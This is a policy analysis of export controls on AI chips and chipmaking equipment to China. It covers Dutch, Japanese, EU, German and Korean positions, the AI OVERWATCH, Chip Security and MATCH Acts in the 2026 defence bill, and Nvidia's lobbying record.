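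ASML's size gives it easy access to ministers. Schreinemacher wrote that the government works closely with companies when it introduces controls, so that they know the rules and have time to adapt. In 2024 the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters, after the company suggested it might expand abroad. The prime minister, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma all used the Dutch king and queen's 2026 visit to the United States to warn that measures like the MATCH Act could hurt Dutch chip companies.

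### ASML's argument that controls would backfire

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that further limits on immersion machines might slow China down but would also push it to build its own. On the company's earnings call, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said major Chinese competition was unlikely. Losing access to ASML's tools would motivate China more, he said, but it would still have "a very, very long way to go".

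The two statements can both be true, but together they weaken the case against a ban. If China needs many years to catch up even when it tries harder, a ban would deprive its factories of machines long before a serious rival emerged. An American official who wants a five-year lead might accept that, while ASML has more reason to worry about a competitor in fifteen years. China is also working on its own machines while sales continue. The Vanguard USA mentions a July report that a Chinese company had begun manufacturing an immersion machine, though analysts doubt how quickly it could increase production.

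IO+ reports Dassen's estimate that a full ban on servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Servicing and upgrades in China brought in only about 4 per cent of revenue in 2025, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese factories would no longer buy if nobody could repair them. ASML could recover part of the loss elsewhere. It expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. But customers outside China would have to want immersion machines, and EUV machines need different parts.

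### Japan and Tokyo Electron

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers. In 2023 METI added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list, so exporters need individual licences to ship them to China and many other destinations. The minister at the time said Japan had no particular country in mind. As in the Netherlands, the formal control applies to an item, and officials decide how to treat each buyer.

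Tokyo Electron earned 34.1 per cent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2026, or about ¥833 billion of ¥2,443.5 billion, according to Envalith. That is more than ASML's 29.1 per cent for 2025 but well below Tokyo Electron's own 44 per cent for 2024, a figure that Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) takes from the House Select Committee's report. Fortune (2023) reported that a few months after Japan's own controls took effect, China's share of Tokyo Electron's quarterly sales had risen to 43 per cent from 24 per cent a year earlier, because Chinese factories were buying so many of the less advanced machines that the rules did not cover.

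Competition from Chinese suppliers is now reducing Japanese toolmakers' sales in China, which the controls had not done. TrendForce (2026) reports that the combined sales in China of Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric fell by nearly 20 per cent in the same financial year, while Chinese toolmakers gained market share. Tokyo Electron therefore has more immediate reason than ASML to fear that a ban would send customers to Chinese rivals.

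METI, which subsidises Japan's chip industry and licenses its exports, is probably sympathetic to Tokyo Electron. But Japan has several large toolmakers, including Nikon, which makes immersion lithography machines, so its government has to consider a whole industry, while the Dutch government has one dominant company to consider.

Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, objected in September 2026 that Chinese restrictions "targeting only Japan" run counter to international practice, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*. A Japanese rule that named China and presumed denial of export licenses would invite the same complaint from Beijing. Japan could answer that its reasons were better, but it would lose the advantage of a law that treats countries alike on paper.

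### The comparison with Nvidia

Washington asks allies to give up sales of chipmaking machines in China while it allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips there and takes a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, and ASML sold about €1.9 billion of machines there in the quarter to September. These sales look much alike to a Dutch minister who has to explain lost orders to parliament. Sjoerdsma's letters focus on sovereignty and economic harm, and mostly leave this comparison to critics outside the government. According to IO+, critics including the members of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany argue that selective enforcement could erode European trust in the United States.

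American officials can reasonably argue that being stricter on lithography machines than on chips is not a contradiction. A chip ages quickly and leaves the buyer dependent on the next one, while a machine can produce chips for many years and helps the buyer do without imports. The fee is harder to defend, because paying the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments in November, but the allies object to the American policy of considering licences for them, which remained in place.

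### Chinese retaliation

China can retaliate against a country that agrees to an American demand, for example by withholding materials. In 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, and extended the rules to foreign products that contain them. ASML uses rare-earth magnets in its machines and had begun preparing for restrictions in early 2024. China then suspended the measures for a year as part of its trade agreement with the United States. ASML had seen no material effect on its customers by the time of its annual report.

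In 2026 China also issued decrees against foreign companies that help carry out other countries' sanctions. One allows countermeasures against laws that, in Beijing's view, unlawfully claim authority beyond a country's borders. Sjoerdsma told parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) that China also plans a list of organisations and people who cooperate with such laws. IO+ reports heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If Washington ordered ASML to stop servicing a machine at SMIC, ASML might have to choose between an American penalty and a Chinese one.

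These decrees give the Dutch another reason to make the decision themselves. When The Hague refuses to license a machine built in the Netherlands, it is applying ordinary domestic law, which is harder for Beijing to call extraterritorial. China can still retaliate in other ways. In late 2025, after the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from China, which left European carmakers short of parts. Segye Ilbo reports that relations cooled rapidly after the dispute and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to visit China in spring 2027.

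Japan is more exposed. It buys about 60 per cent of its imported rare earths from China. A three-month cutoff could cost Japanese businesses ¥660 billion, or 0.11 per cent of annual output, and a year-long one 0.43 per cent, according to a Nomura Research Institute estimate in The Straits Times' *Japan says China's dual-use export ban 'unacceptable', rare earths in crosshairs*. China has already taken several measures against Japan:

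- In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military use.
- In June it barred such exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list, as 闫 (2026), in *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, reports.
- In September it required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent.

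The quarrel began with Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about a possible attack on Taiwan, not with chip controls, so its lesson for Tokyo is ambiguous. Japan may have gained little by limiting its controls on chipmaking tools, since this did not protect it from retaliation over Taiwan. But China can still tighten rare-earth supplies much further, and a new ban on tools could give it a reason to do so.

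### What the EU could do

Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to reduce the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using any of them against the MATCH Act. The best known is the Blocking Statute, which the EU adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses those laws cause. The European Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

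If the Commission listed the MATCH Act in the annex, ASML would break European law by complying with the act. If it didn't comply, it could face American fines or lose access to American parts. ASML could hardly risk that, since it has factories in Connecticut and California and made 13 per cent of its machine sales in the United States in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission can permit a company to comply when not complying would seriously harm it, but then the statute would have little effect. The EU updated the annex in 2018 after Washington restored sanctions on Iran, and the French oil company Total and other large European firms left Iran anyway.

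The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, targets the government applying the pressure. After a qualified majority of member states finds that coercion has taken place, the EU can restrict that country's goods, services, investment or access to public contracts. Using it against Washington could start a trade war with the country most EU members rely on for defence. Some critics of the Dutch government see ASML as Europe's best source of leverage, because American chipmakers need its machines too. But withholding them would deprive ASML of the American sales the policy was meant to protect.

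### Germany and South Korea

Germany's main interest is as a supplier. Carl Zeiss SMT is the only company that makes the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines, and ASML warns that it would effectively have to stop operating if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a long period. ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods from Zeiss in 2025, according to longform.social. A drop in Chinese orders for ASML's machines would therefore hurt German factories, and a control on components could affect them directly. Germany may also have its own veto, since a licence requirement on optics would affect every lithography machine ASML makes.

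South Korea is concerned mainly as a buyer of chipmaking equipment, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large chip factories in China. The United States used to let them bring in equipment under open-ended approvals but switched to yearly ones at the end of 2025. Kyunghyang Shinmun quotes an industry official who fears that wider American controls could interfere with upgrades at these plants. Korean companies could lose production even though their country makes few of the restricted machines, so Seoul has reason to seek exemptions for particular factories whatever happens to ASML.

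### Are these governments protecting one company?

American critics reply that allied governments present commercial interests as principles. John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee argues that the Dutch are mistaken even about ASML's interests, because Beijing will use the company's machines to build a Chinese industry and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". The Dutch framework gives some support to the first criticism, because it counts technological leadership among its security aims and ASML needs revenue to stay ahead.

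The simplest version of this charge, that the Dutch government cares only about ASML's sales, does not fit the controls it has accepted. It has kept EUV machines out of China, required licences for immersion DUV machines, and in early 2025 added measuring and inspection tools to the list, closely following American policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. The EUV restriction stops ASML from selling its most valuable product in a very large market. Japan's controls also cover products from several of its own companies.

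The critics have a stronger case on results. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The share of Tokyo Electron's sales that came from China also rose after Japan's rules took effect. Both governments restricted the most advanced machines and left a large trade in the rest. This is how a targeted policy should work if older machines pose little danger, but a government would also choose it to satisfy Washington at the lowest cost to its companies.

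The older immersion machines are the hardest case, since they earn ASML a lot of money and can also help make AI chips. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the Dutch government weighs the two, because Schreinemacher put part of the reasoning in a confidential annex for members of parliament and Sjoerdsma declines to discuss individual companies or talks with other governments. Publishing how many licences the government refuses, by type of machine and use, would answer the charge better than another statement about sovereignty.

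## Should Congress fix the limits in law or leave them to the president

Members of Congress from both parties want to write limits on AI chips into law, so that no president can relax them alone. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the NDAA: the AI OVERWATCH Act, which limits sales of AI chips to China; the Chip Security Act, which requires checks on where exported chips end up; and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools. Maggie Eastland, who reported the agreement for Bloomberg, expected the final text within days, but both chambers still had to pass it.

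### The case for a law

Supporters of a statute point to how often the executive has changed course. David Feith, who used to direct technology policy at the National Security Council, reviewed the record in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). The administration lifted its block on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, the same month its AI Action Plan promised to deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. It later approved the more capable H200.

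Informal decisions can also leave unintended gaps. According to Feith, American rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies inside and outside China, and the Biden administration folded those restrictions into the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, it apparently left the subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Malaysia or Singapore free to buy servers full of Blackwell chips. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a licence.

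A statute is harder to undo than a BIS rule, because repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsor the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act together, and John Moolenaar co-sponsored the House bill. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another former National Security Council official, also wants Congress to act. A law would make personal ties to the president less valuable, and *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that chip policy under Trump depended largely on his ties with a few chief executives.

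### The case for discretion

In September 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the administration's case against the GAIN AI Act, the earlier bill to put American chip buyers first. He urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). He warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips, and that the United States could lose to Huawei unless American companies could sell more widely, especially to allies. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes the same argument, predicting that the country with the largest ecosystem of developers and software will win.

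This is Jensen Huang's argument about developers, applied to the whole American AI industry, and it has the same problem in China, where Beijing restricts what its companies may buy. It also gives little reason to prefer either Congress or the president, because Congress could write a permissive law as easily as a strict one. It supports leaving the limits to the president only if the right limits change quickly, for example because Huawei suddenly makes far more chips, and BIS would notice and respond sooner than Congress.

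BIS can act sooner than Congress, and sometimes it acts to tighten controls. It needed no new law to block the H20, and it restricted remote access while the House's bill was still pending in the Senate. Someone who wants strict controls therefore has some reason to value discretion, at least under a president who shares that aim.

The other argument for discretion is that it gives the president leverage in negotiations. A president who can grant or refuse chips can ask for something in return, as Washington did with the United Arab Emirates. Under a fixed ban, the president could no longer offer them. Akin reports that the administration feared the GAIN AI Act would conflict with its chip deals with China.

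### What happened to the Affiliates Rule

The government has already bargained with one control in this way. Before September 2025, an Entity List listing covered only the named company. A new company 70 per cent owned by a listed Chinese chipmaker could therefore buy what its parent could not, until BIS found it and listed it too. That month BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Under the rule, the new company would have needed a licence from its first order.

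Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce at the end of October. In November the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls for the same period.

Feith describes this as a retreat under threat of retaliation, which let listed companies go back to buying through affiliates. A defender of the truce would reply that American factories needed the rare earths, and that Trump could get them only because he had something to give up. The order of events weakens this defense. China adopted the wider rare-earth controls after the Affiliates Rule, so this part of the truce mostly returned both countries to where they had stood in September. Still, Beijing had already restricted some rare earths that April, and might have gone further without the American rule. The truce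 also covered tariffs and port fees, so the value of any one concession can't be determined.

If Congress had written the 50 per cent test into law, Trump could not have suspended it. Beijing might have seen no point in asking, or it might have kept its rare-earth controls and held out for something else. Supporters of a statute are counting on the first outcome. Congress can also let the Commerce Secretary waive a control, as it did in the 2024 law on Iran. A waiver preserves some bargaining power, but it also allows the kind of deal Feith objects to.

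### How the AI OVERWATCH Act works

The U.S. Senate's version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced in April, creates two classes of data-centre chip. "Covered" chips include those that reach the October 2023 limits on processing power and density, and those with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth test adds Nvidia's H20, which the 2023 limits left out. A seller needs a separate licence for each export of covered chips to a company that is based in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

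BIS must refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, which is one that meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more;
- a first sale after 1 January 2026 and a score that reaches the October 2023 limits.

The H200, at about 16,000 TPP, is covered but not restricted. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and is restricted. The date test is meant to stop companies from designing new chips to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. A new chip with half the B200's performance would have a TPP of about 18,000, below 21,000, but BIS would still have to refuse it because it came out after the cutoff.

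The review process applies to covered chips that are not restricted. At least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days in the summer, BIS must send one committee in each chamber the application, the proposed conditions and several certifications. BIS has to certify, among other things, that

- the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, directly or indirectly;
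- American buyers will not go short of chips or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory;
- the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues in particular that American buyers should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern.

The April text would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It set no deadline for the strategy, so slow drafting could have kept the H200 out of China for a long time. The strategy must determine whether China would cut back its own chip effort if it could buy American chips. That is the central question in the dispute between Huang and Dario Amodei, and the government has never had to answer it in writing.

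The AI OVERWATCH Act changed as it moved through Congress. The text that a House committee approved in January would have banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). A later version entered the Senate's defence bill in July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

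| | House bill, January 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Senate defence bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Banned for at least two years | Banned with no end date | Banned for 18 months |
| Less advanced AI chips | Congress has 30 days to block a licence | Committees get 30 days' notice and certifications | Commerce certifies to Congress before approval |

The House bill would have let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The procedure comes from arms sales, where it has been of little use to Congress because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The absence of this power from the Senate text therefore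 matters less than it seems. Under either text, the committees would get the details of a sale in advance and have a month to object publicly.

The later versions put more emphasis on remote access. The January 2026 rule on the H200 already required exporters to disclose more about remote users in other countries, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The July version of the Act requires Commerce to certify that a sale will not help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. Eastland adds that the bill heading for the final package includes provisions, supported by Senator Dave McCormick, against Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

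The Act would also loosen one set of controls. Under the April text, American companies that meet security standards could ship covered chips without a licence to most countries outside the arms-embargoed group, as long as they kept control of the chips and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. If this exemption became law, a later president might need Congress's approval to limit American data centres in the Gulf.

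### How the Chip Security Act works

Licences don't stop smugglers from diverting chips after an approved sale. Feith cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, is a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The first draft of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Bill Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require every covered chip to have a way of verifying its location. In one technique, a trusted server sends the chip a coded request that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, because the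 round trip from a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds. The check works less well near a border, and slow networks can make a chip in a permitted location seem too far away.

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group said tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that building location checks into chips would make them less secure. The objection is reasonable, since a channel that reports on a chip gives hackers something extra to attack. The channel could also put off buyers who fear Washington would use it to spy on them.

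Later drafts gave companies more options. A July 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee defined "security mechanism" broadly enough to include on-site audits, inventories and regular certifications by an American company that controls the chips. By June 2026 the text had the government first assess, in consultation with the public, which mechanisms would work (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The version in the defence package directs Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

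Nvidia has since decided to make some foreign customers use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits. The requirement covers "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The decision undercuts the claim that tracking may be infeasible, at least for large data centres that cooperate. It is less clear that the software would catch smugglers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors alleged that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro took part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. People running such a scheme would try to disable the software, and buyers who are not neoclouds do not have to install it. Even so, investigators would know where to look if a chip stopped reporting, and they usually lack such leads now.

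### Lobbying before and after a law passes

A law protects a limit only once it has passed. Until then, companies can lobby hundreds of members of Congress as well as the White House, and in 2025 Nvidia got the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. The changes to this year's bills mostly favoured industry. The Blackwell ban was given an end date, and the Chip Security Act was changed to accept inventories in place of location checks. Lobbying may have caused these changes, or legislators may have thought that a permanent ban was unwise or that a single tracking method was too risky.

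Officials still have considerable discretion after a law passes. Any sale of AI chips to China slightly narrows the American lead in computing power, so a strict official could find that no sale meets the Act's third certification, while a lenient one could approve almost any sale by finding the effect too small to count. The Act would become part of the Export Control Reform Act, which closes the ordinary route to judicial review, so outsiders probably could not challenge a careless certification in court. The Business Times notes that the work would fall to an agency that both parties consider short of experts, and that a reluctant executive tends to enforce laws loosely.

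Companies would therefore have less to gain from lobbying over Blackwell chips, because BIS would have to refuse those licences regardless of its own view. Lobbying over the H200 would be nearly as worthwhile as before, because the Act relies on officials' judgement there, though the Act would at least require those officials to give Congress their reasons.

### Limits that age

Nvidia's best chip scored about 5,000 TPP in 2020, 16,000 in 2022 and 36,000 in 2024. A fixed limit of 21,000 would therefore exclude more of Nvidia's range every year, and the chips China can buy would fall further behind those Americans can buy. Many supporters of the Act would welcome that. The limit would stop making sense if Huawei could sell large numbers of chips as good as the ones it blocks, but Feith cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the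 United States in 2026. A fixed limit can also become too loose if designers make a chip more useful for AI without raising its TPP, as Nvidia did with the H20's fast memory.

The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act makes it easier for BIS to tighten the definition of covered chips than to loosen it. Any product that BIS adds to the control list's main entry for AI chips automatically becomes a covered chip. If BIS removes a product from that entry, the Act's own numerical limits still apply to it. To change those limits, BIS must wait until two years after the strategy goes to Congress, consult the committees, and win a majority vote on a panel with other departments, including Defense. Brian Mast, the bill's House sponsor, kept the vote requirement in the version he filed in June (House Rules Committee, 2026).

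Two years is a long wait, about the time Nvidia took to go from the H100 to the B200. If the final text combines that wait with the 18-month ban, the ban could expire before BIS is allowed to update the numbers that define it.

The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose how to track chips, so the department can adopt better methods as engineers develop them. But a department that dislikes the law could also settle for occasional inventories.

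Letting limits expire is the simplest way to deal with them becoming outdated, and it also returns the decision to the president. If Trump signs the defence bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would run until June 2028, about seven months before the end of his term. By then Blackwell will be an old chip, and Congress would have to vote again to keep the ban.

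## When chipmakers' lobbying changed the rules and when it failed

In December 2025 congressional leaders kept the GAIN AI Act out of the yearly defence bill, as Nvidia had urged. A year later, at the same stage of the next defence bill, they agreed to attach three stricter bills, even though Nvidia had just spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter. Money alone doesn't decide these contests, but it is harder to establish what does, because the companies often wanted what President Trump wanted, and he had heard their case many times before he made up his mind.

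### What Nvidia and its trade association spent

Organisations that lobby the federal government report their spending, the bills they lobbied on and the lobbyists they used every quarter. Nvidia spent very little on lobbying before BIS restricted its best chips in October 2022. Its spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists increased from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, puts the 2025 total at $4.95 million, up from $640,000 in 2024.

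The $4.95 million Nvidia spent on lobbying is less than a fifth of the $26.29 million that Meta spent in 2025. Nvidia could have afforded far more, because its data-centre business takes in $4.95 million about every seven minutes at its mid-2026 rate.

To compare the spending with the decisions, this section uses reports on single quarters from Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, Quiver Quantitative, Nvidia (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The figures for 2023 and for April to September 2025 are Issue One's totals minus the figures for the other periods.

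| Period | Nvidia's spending | Decisions during or soon after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 | BIS restricts the A100 and H100 |
| 2023 | about $0.5 million | BIS restricts the A800 and H800 |
| 2024 | $640,000 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January to March 2025 | nearly $1 million | The government requires licences for the H20 |
| April to September 2025 | about $2.5 million | BIS stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule; the government agrees to license the H20 |
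| October to December 2025 | $1.46 million | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act; Trump approves the H200 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million | BIS sets conditions for H200 sales |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million | BIS confirms that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences |
| July to September 2026 | $2.15 million | Congressional leaders agree to attach three chip bills to the NDAA |

Nvidia lost when it spent little on lobbying and won when it spent more, until its worst defeat followed its most expensive quarter. Companies hire more lobbyists when they are in trouble, so this doesn't mean that lobbying backfired in 2026.

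The Semiconductor Industry Association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, including $250,000 on outside firms. CBS News calls the total the largest in the association's history. Spending did not surge during that time, with $500,000 reported for the first quarter of 2025 (Semiconductor Industry Association (2025)) and $450,000 in the April 2026 filing (Semiconductor Industry Association (2026)). The association's *Lobbying Report* (2026) shows that the money also paid for work on visas, chemicals, research funding and tax credits.

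Some larger published totals are doubtful. CBS News describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million, but Nvidia and the association spent less than $7 million combined in 2025. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace the other $3.7 million in the filings. Infobae gives $6 million for Nvidia in 2025, $1 million more than Issue One. It also gives $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, although the quarterly figures above add up to $4.69 million. Adding the fees that outside firms report separately would produce gaps like these, but it would probably count some money twice, because a company's own total normally includes what it pays those firms.

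According to Eastland, Senator Jim Banks told Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia spent roughly that much on lobbying for all issues combined in 2025. Companies do not have to break down their lobbying spending by bill, so nobody outside Nvidia knows how much it spent on this one.

### Access that the filings leave out

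An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the client over three months. A chief executive who visits the president every few weeks will not reach that threshold. Nvidia named five in-house lobbyists in its report for January to March 2026, but not Huang or Tim Teter, the company's general counsel. Most of the 34 lobbyists in 2025 therefore probably worked for outside firms.

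Four of the five lobbyists had held government posts, including in the White House, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. One had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a longtime member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and is listed as a lobbyist for the Semiconductor Industry Association in its third-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025). People with this experience know how government offices work and whom to call. Nvidia's report lists the agencies they contacted, including Commerce, the Treasury and the National Security Council, but not which officials they spoke to or what they asked for.

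Three people familiar with the contacts told CBS News that Nvidia's Teter was regularly in touch with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Two of the three said he sometimes called several times a day. A former Commerce official said that colleagues blamed these efforts for a shift in the department toward putting Nvidia's success ahead of national security. Nvidia replied that Teter is "forthright" and engages in respectful discussion.

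Teter has also sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association since 2018. A former official there told CBS News that Nvidia came to dominate the association and would not let it acknowledge the government's security concerns at all. The association's public documents do not fully support this claim. It told BIS in 2024 that it accepted the need to protect national security, and in its 2025 letter against the GAIN AI Act it objected that the bill went beyond technologies that raise such concerns. But its positions were close to Nvidia's. Outsiders cannot see how much of Nvidia's dues paid for lobbying. In a resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, shareholders ask Nvidia for more disclosure and note that Intel, Qualcomm and Cisco report this amount every year.

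Chipmakers can also seek influence through donations, which the quarterly reports do not cover. In her opening statement on 3 December 2026, as transcribed by Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and that Nvidia pledged $25 million to the White House ballroom. By her figures, these gifts would total more than five times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in 2025. Warren suggested that they might explain the administration's leniency, but she offered only timing and motive as evidence. The chip association's donations to members of Congress look too small to matter much. The largest total for any member, $11,000 over about ten years, went to McCaul.

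### What statistical studies can show

Economists get better evidence about lobbying where a government makes many similar decisions. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2010), in *Protection for Free?*, studied requests to Congress to suspend tariffs on particular imports. A suspension was more likely if the companies that wanted it spent more on lobbying, and less likely if their opponents did. A competitor's stated objection had an effect even if the competitor spent nothing. Fotak, Lee and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied companies that asked the first Trump administration for exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had donated to Republicans succeeded more often, and those that had donated to Democrats succeeded less often.

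An export licence resembles a tariff exemption, because officials decide both case by case and can favour one company without changing the general rule. The findings on tariff exemptions therefore make it plausible that lobbying and political ties affect chip licences, but they cannot show that this happened. The big decisions on AI chips are few and unlike one another, and Nvidia was involved in nearly all of them, so there are hardly any cases without its involvement to use for comparison.

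### The Biden administration's rules, 2022 and 2023

Chip companies failed to stop either of the main Biden-era rules. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to pass the October 2022 test, but it needed only the published limits to do this, so the chips are not evidence that companies shaped the test through the industry experts whom BIS consulted.

The heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington in July 2023 to argue against further controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly asked the administration to hold off until it had studied the effects of existing ones. Three months later BIS restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had built to fit the old limits. The industry gained only narrow relief, and Nvidia's sales of those chips had given BIS a reason to tighten the limits.

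Nvidia's low spending may have contributed to these defeats. A simpler explanation is that the officials in charge had decided that China's access to computing power was a security problem and considered the industry's commercial arguments irrelevant. If low spending had been the obstacle, the chief executives' visit should have achieved more, since companies usually pay lobbyists to get that kind of personal access.

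### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia wanted to keep selling the H20 to China without a licence. Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago in early April 2025, and NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had afterwards shelved a plan to restrict the chip. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it, also on 9 April, that it would need a licence, so any reprieve the dinner won lasted only a few days.

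In July the government agreed to grant licences for the H20. Huang had met Trump shortly before, and the White House adviser David Sacks was making much the same argument as Huang. But Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was part of an agreement with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed. By his account, the reversal was a concession to China, so it might have happened without Huang's lobbying.

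Both explanations can be partly right. Even if the president made a concession because of China's control of rare earths, lobbying may have determined which export control he gave up. Washington could have offered many concessions, and allowing H20 sales was an easy choice because the company and a senior adviser were already arguing that those sales would help the United States.

In August, Nvidia and AMD also agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. Nvidia had wanted to sell without restrictions but ended up needing licences and having to give up a share of its revenue, which was better than the April ban but worse than its position in March.

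### How the GAIN AI Act failed

The GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, divided the industry. Microsoft and Amazon backed it, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, in a letter from its chief executive, Neuffer (2025), asked congressional leaders to leave it out of the defence bill. The association objected that officials would presume an export should be denied unless the seller certified that no American buyer wanted the chips or that exporting them would not disrupt supply. It also argued that a company could hold up an export indefinitely just by signalling interest in buying the chips.

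Neuffer also complained that the bill covered chips for gaming consoles and added licence requirements in more than 140 countries, which was a reasonable criticism because its sponsors talked mainly about China. His claim that American buyers did not need the bill was weaker. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an article by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, supports that claim with a White House official's statement in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips, but by November Nvidia was reporting that cloud providers had sold out.

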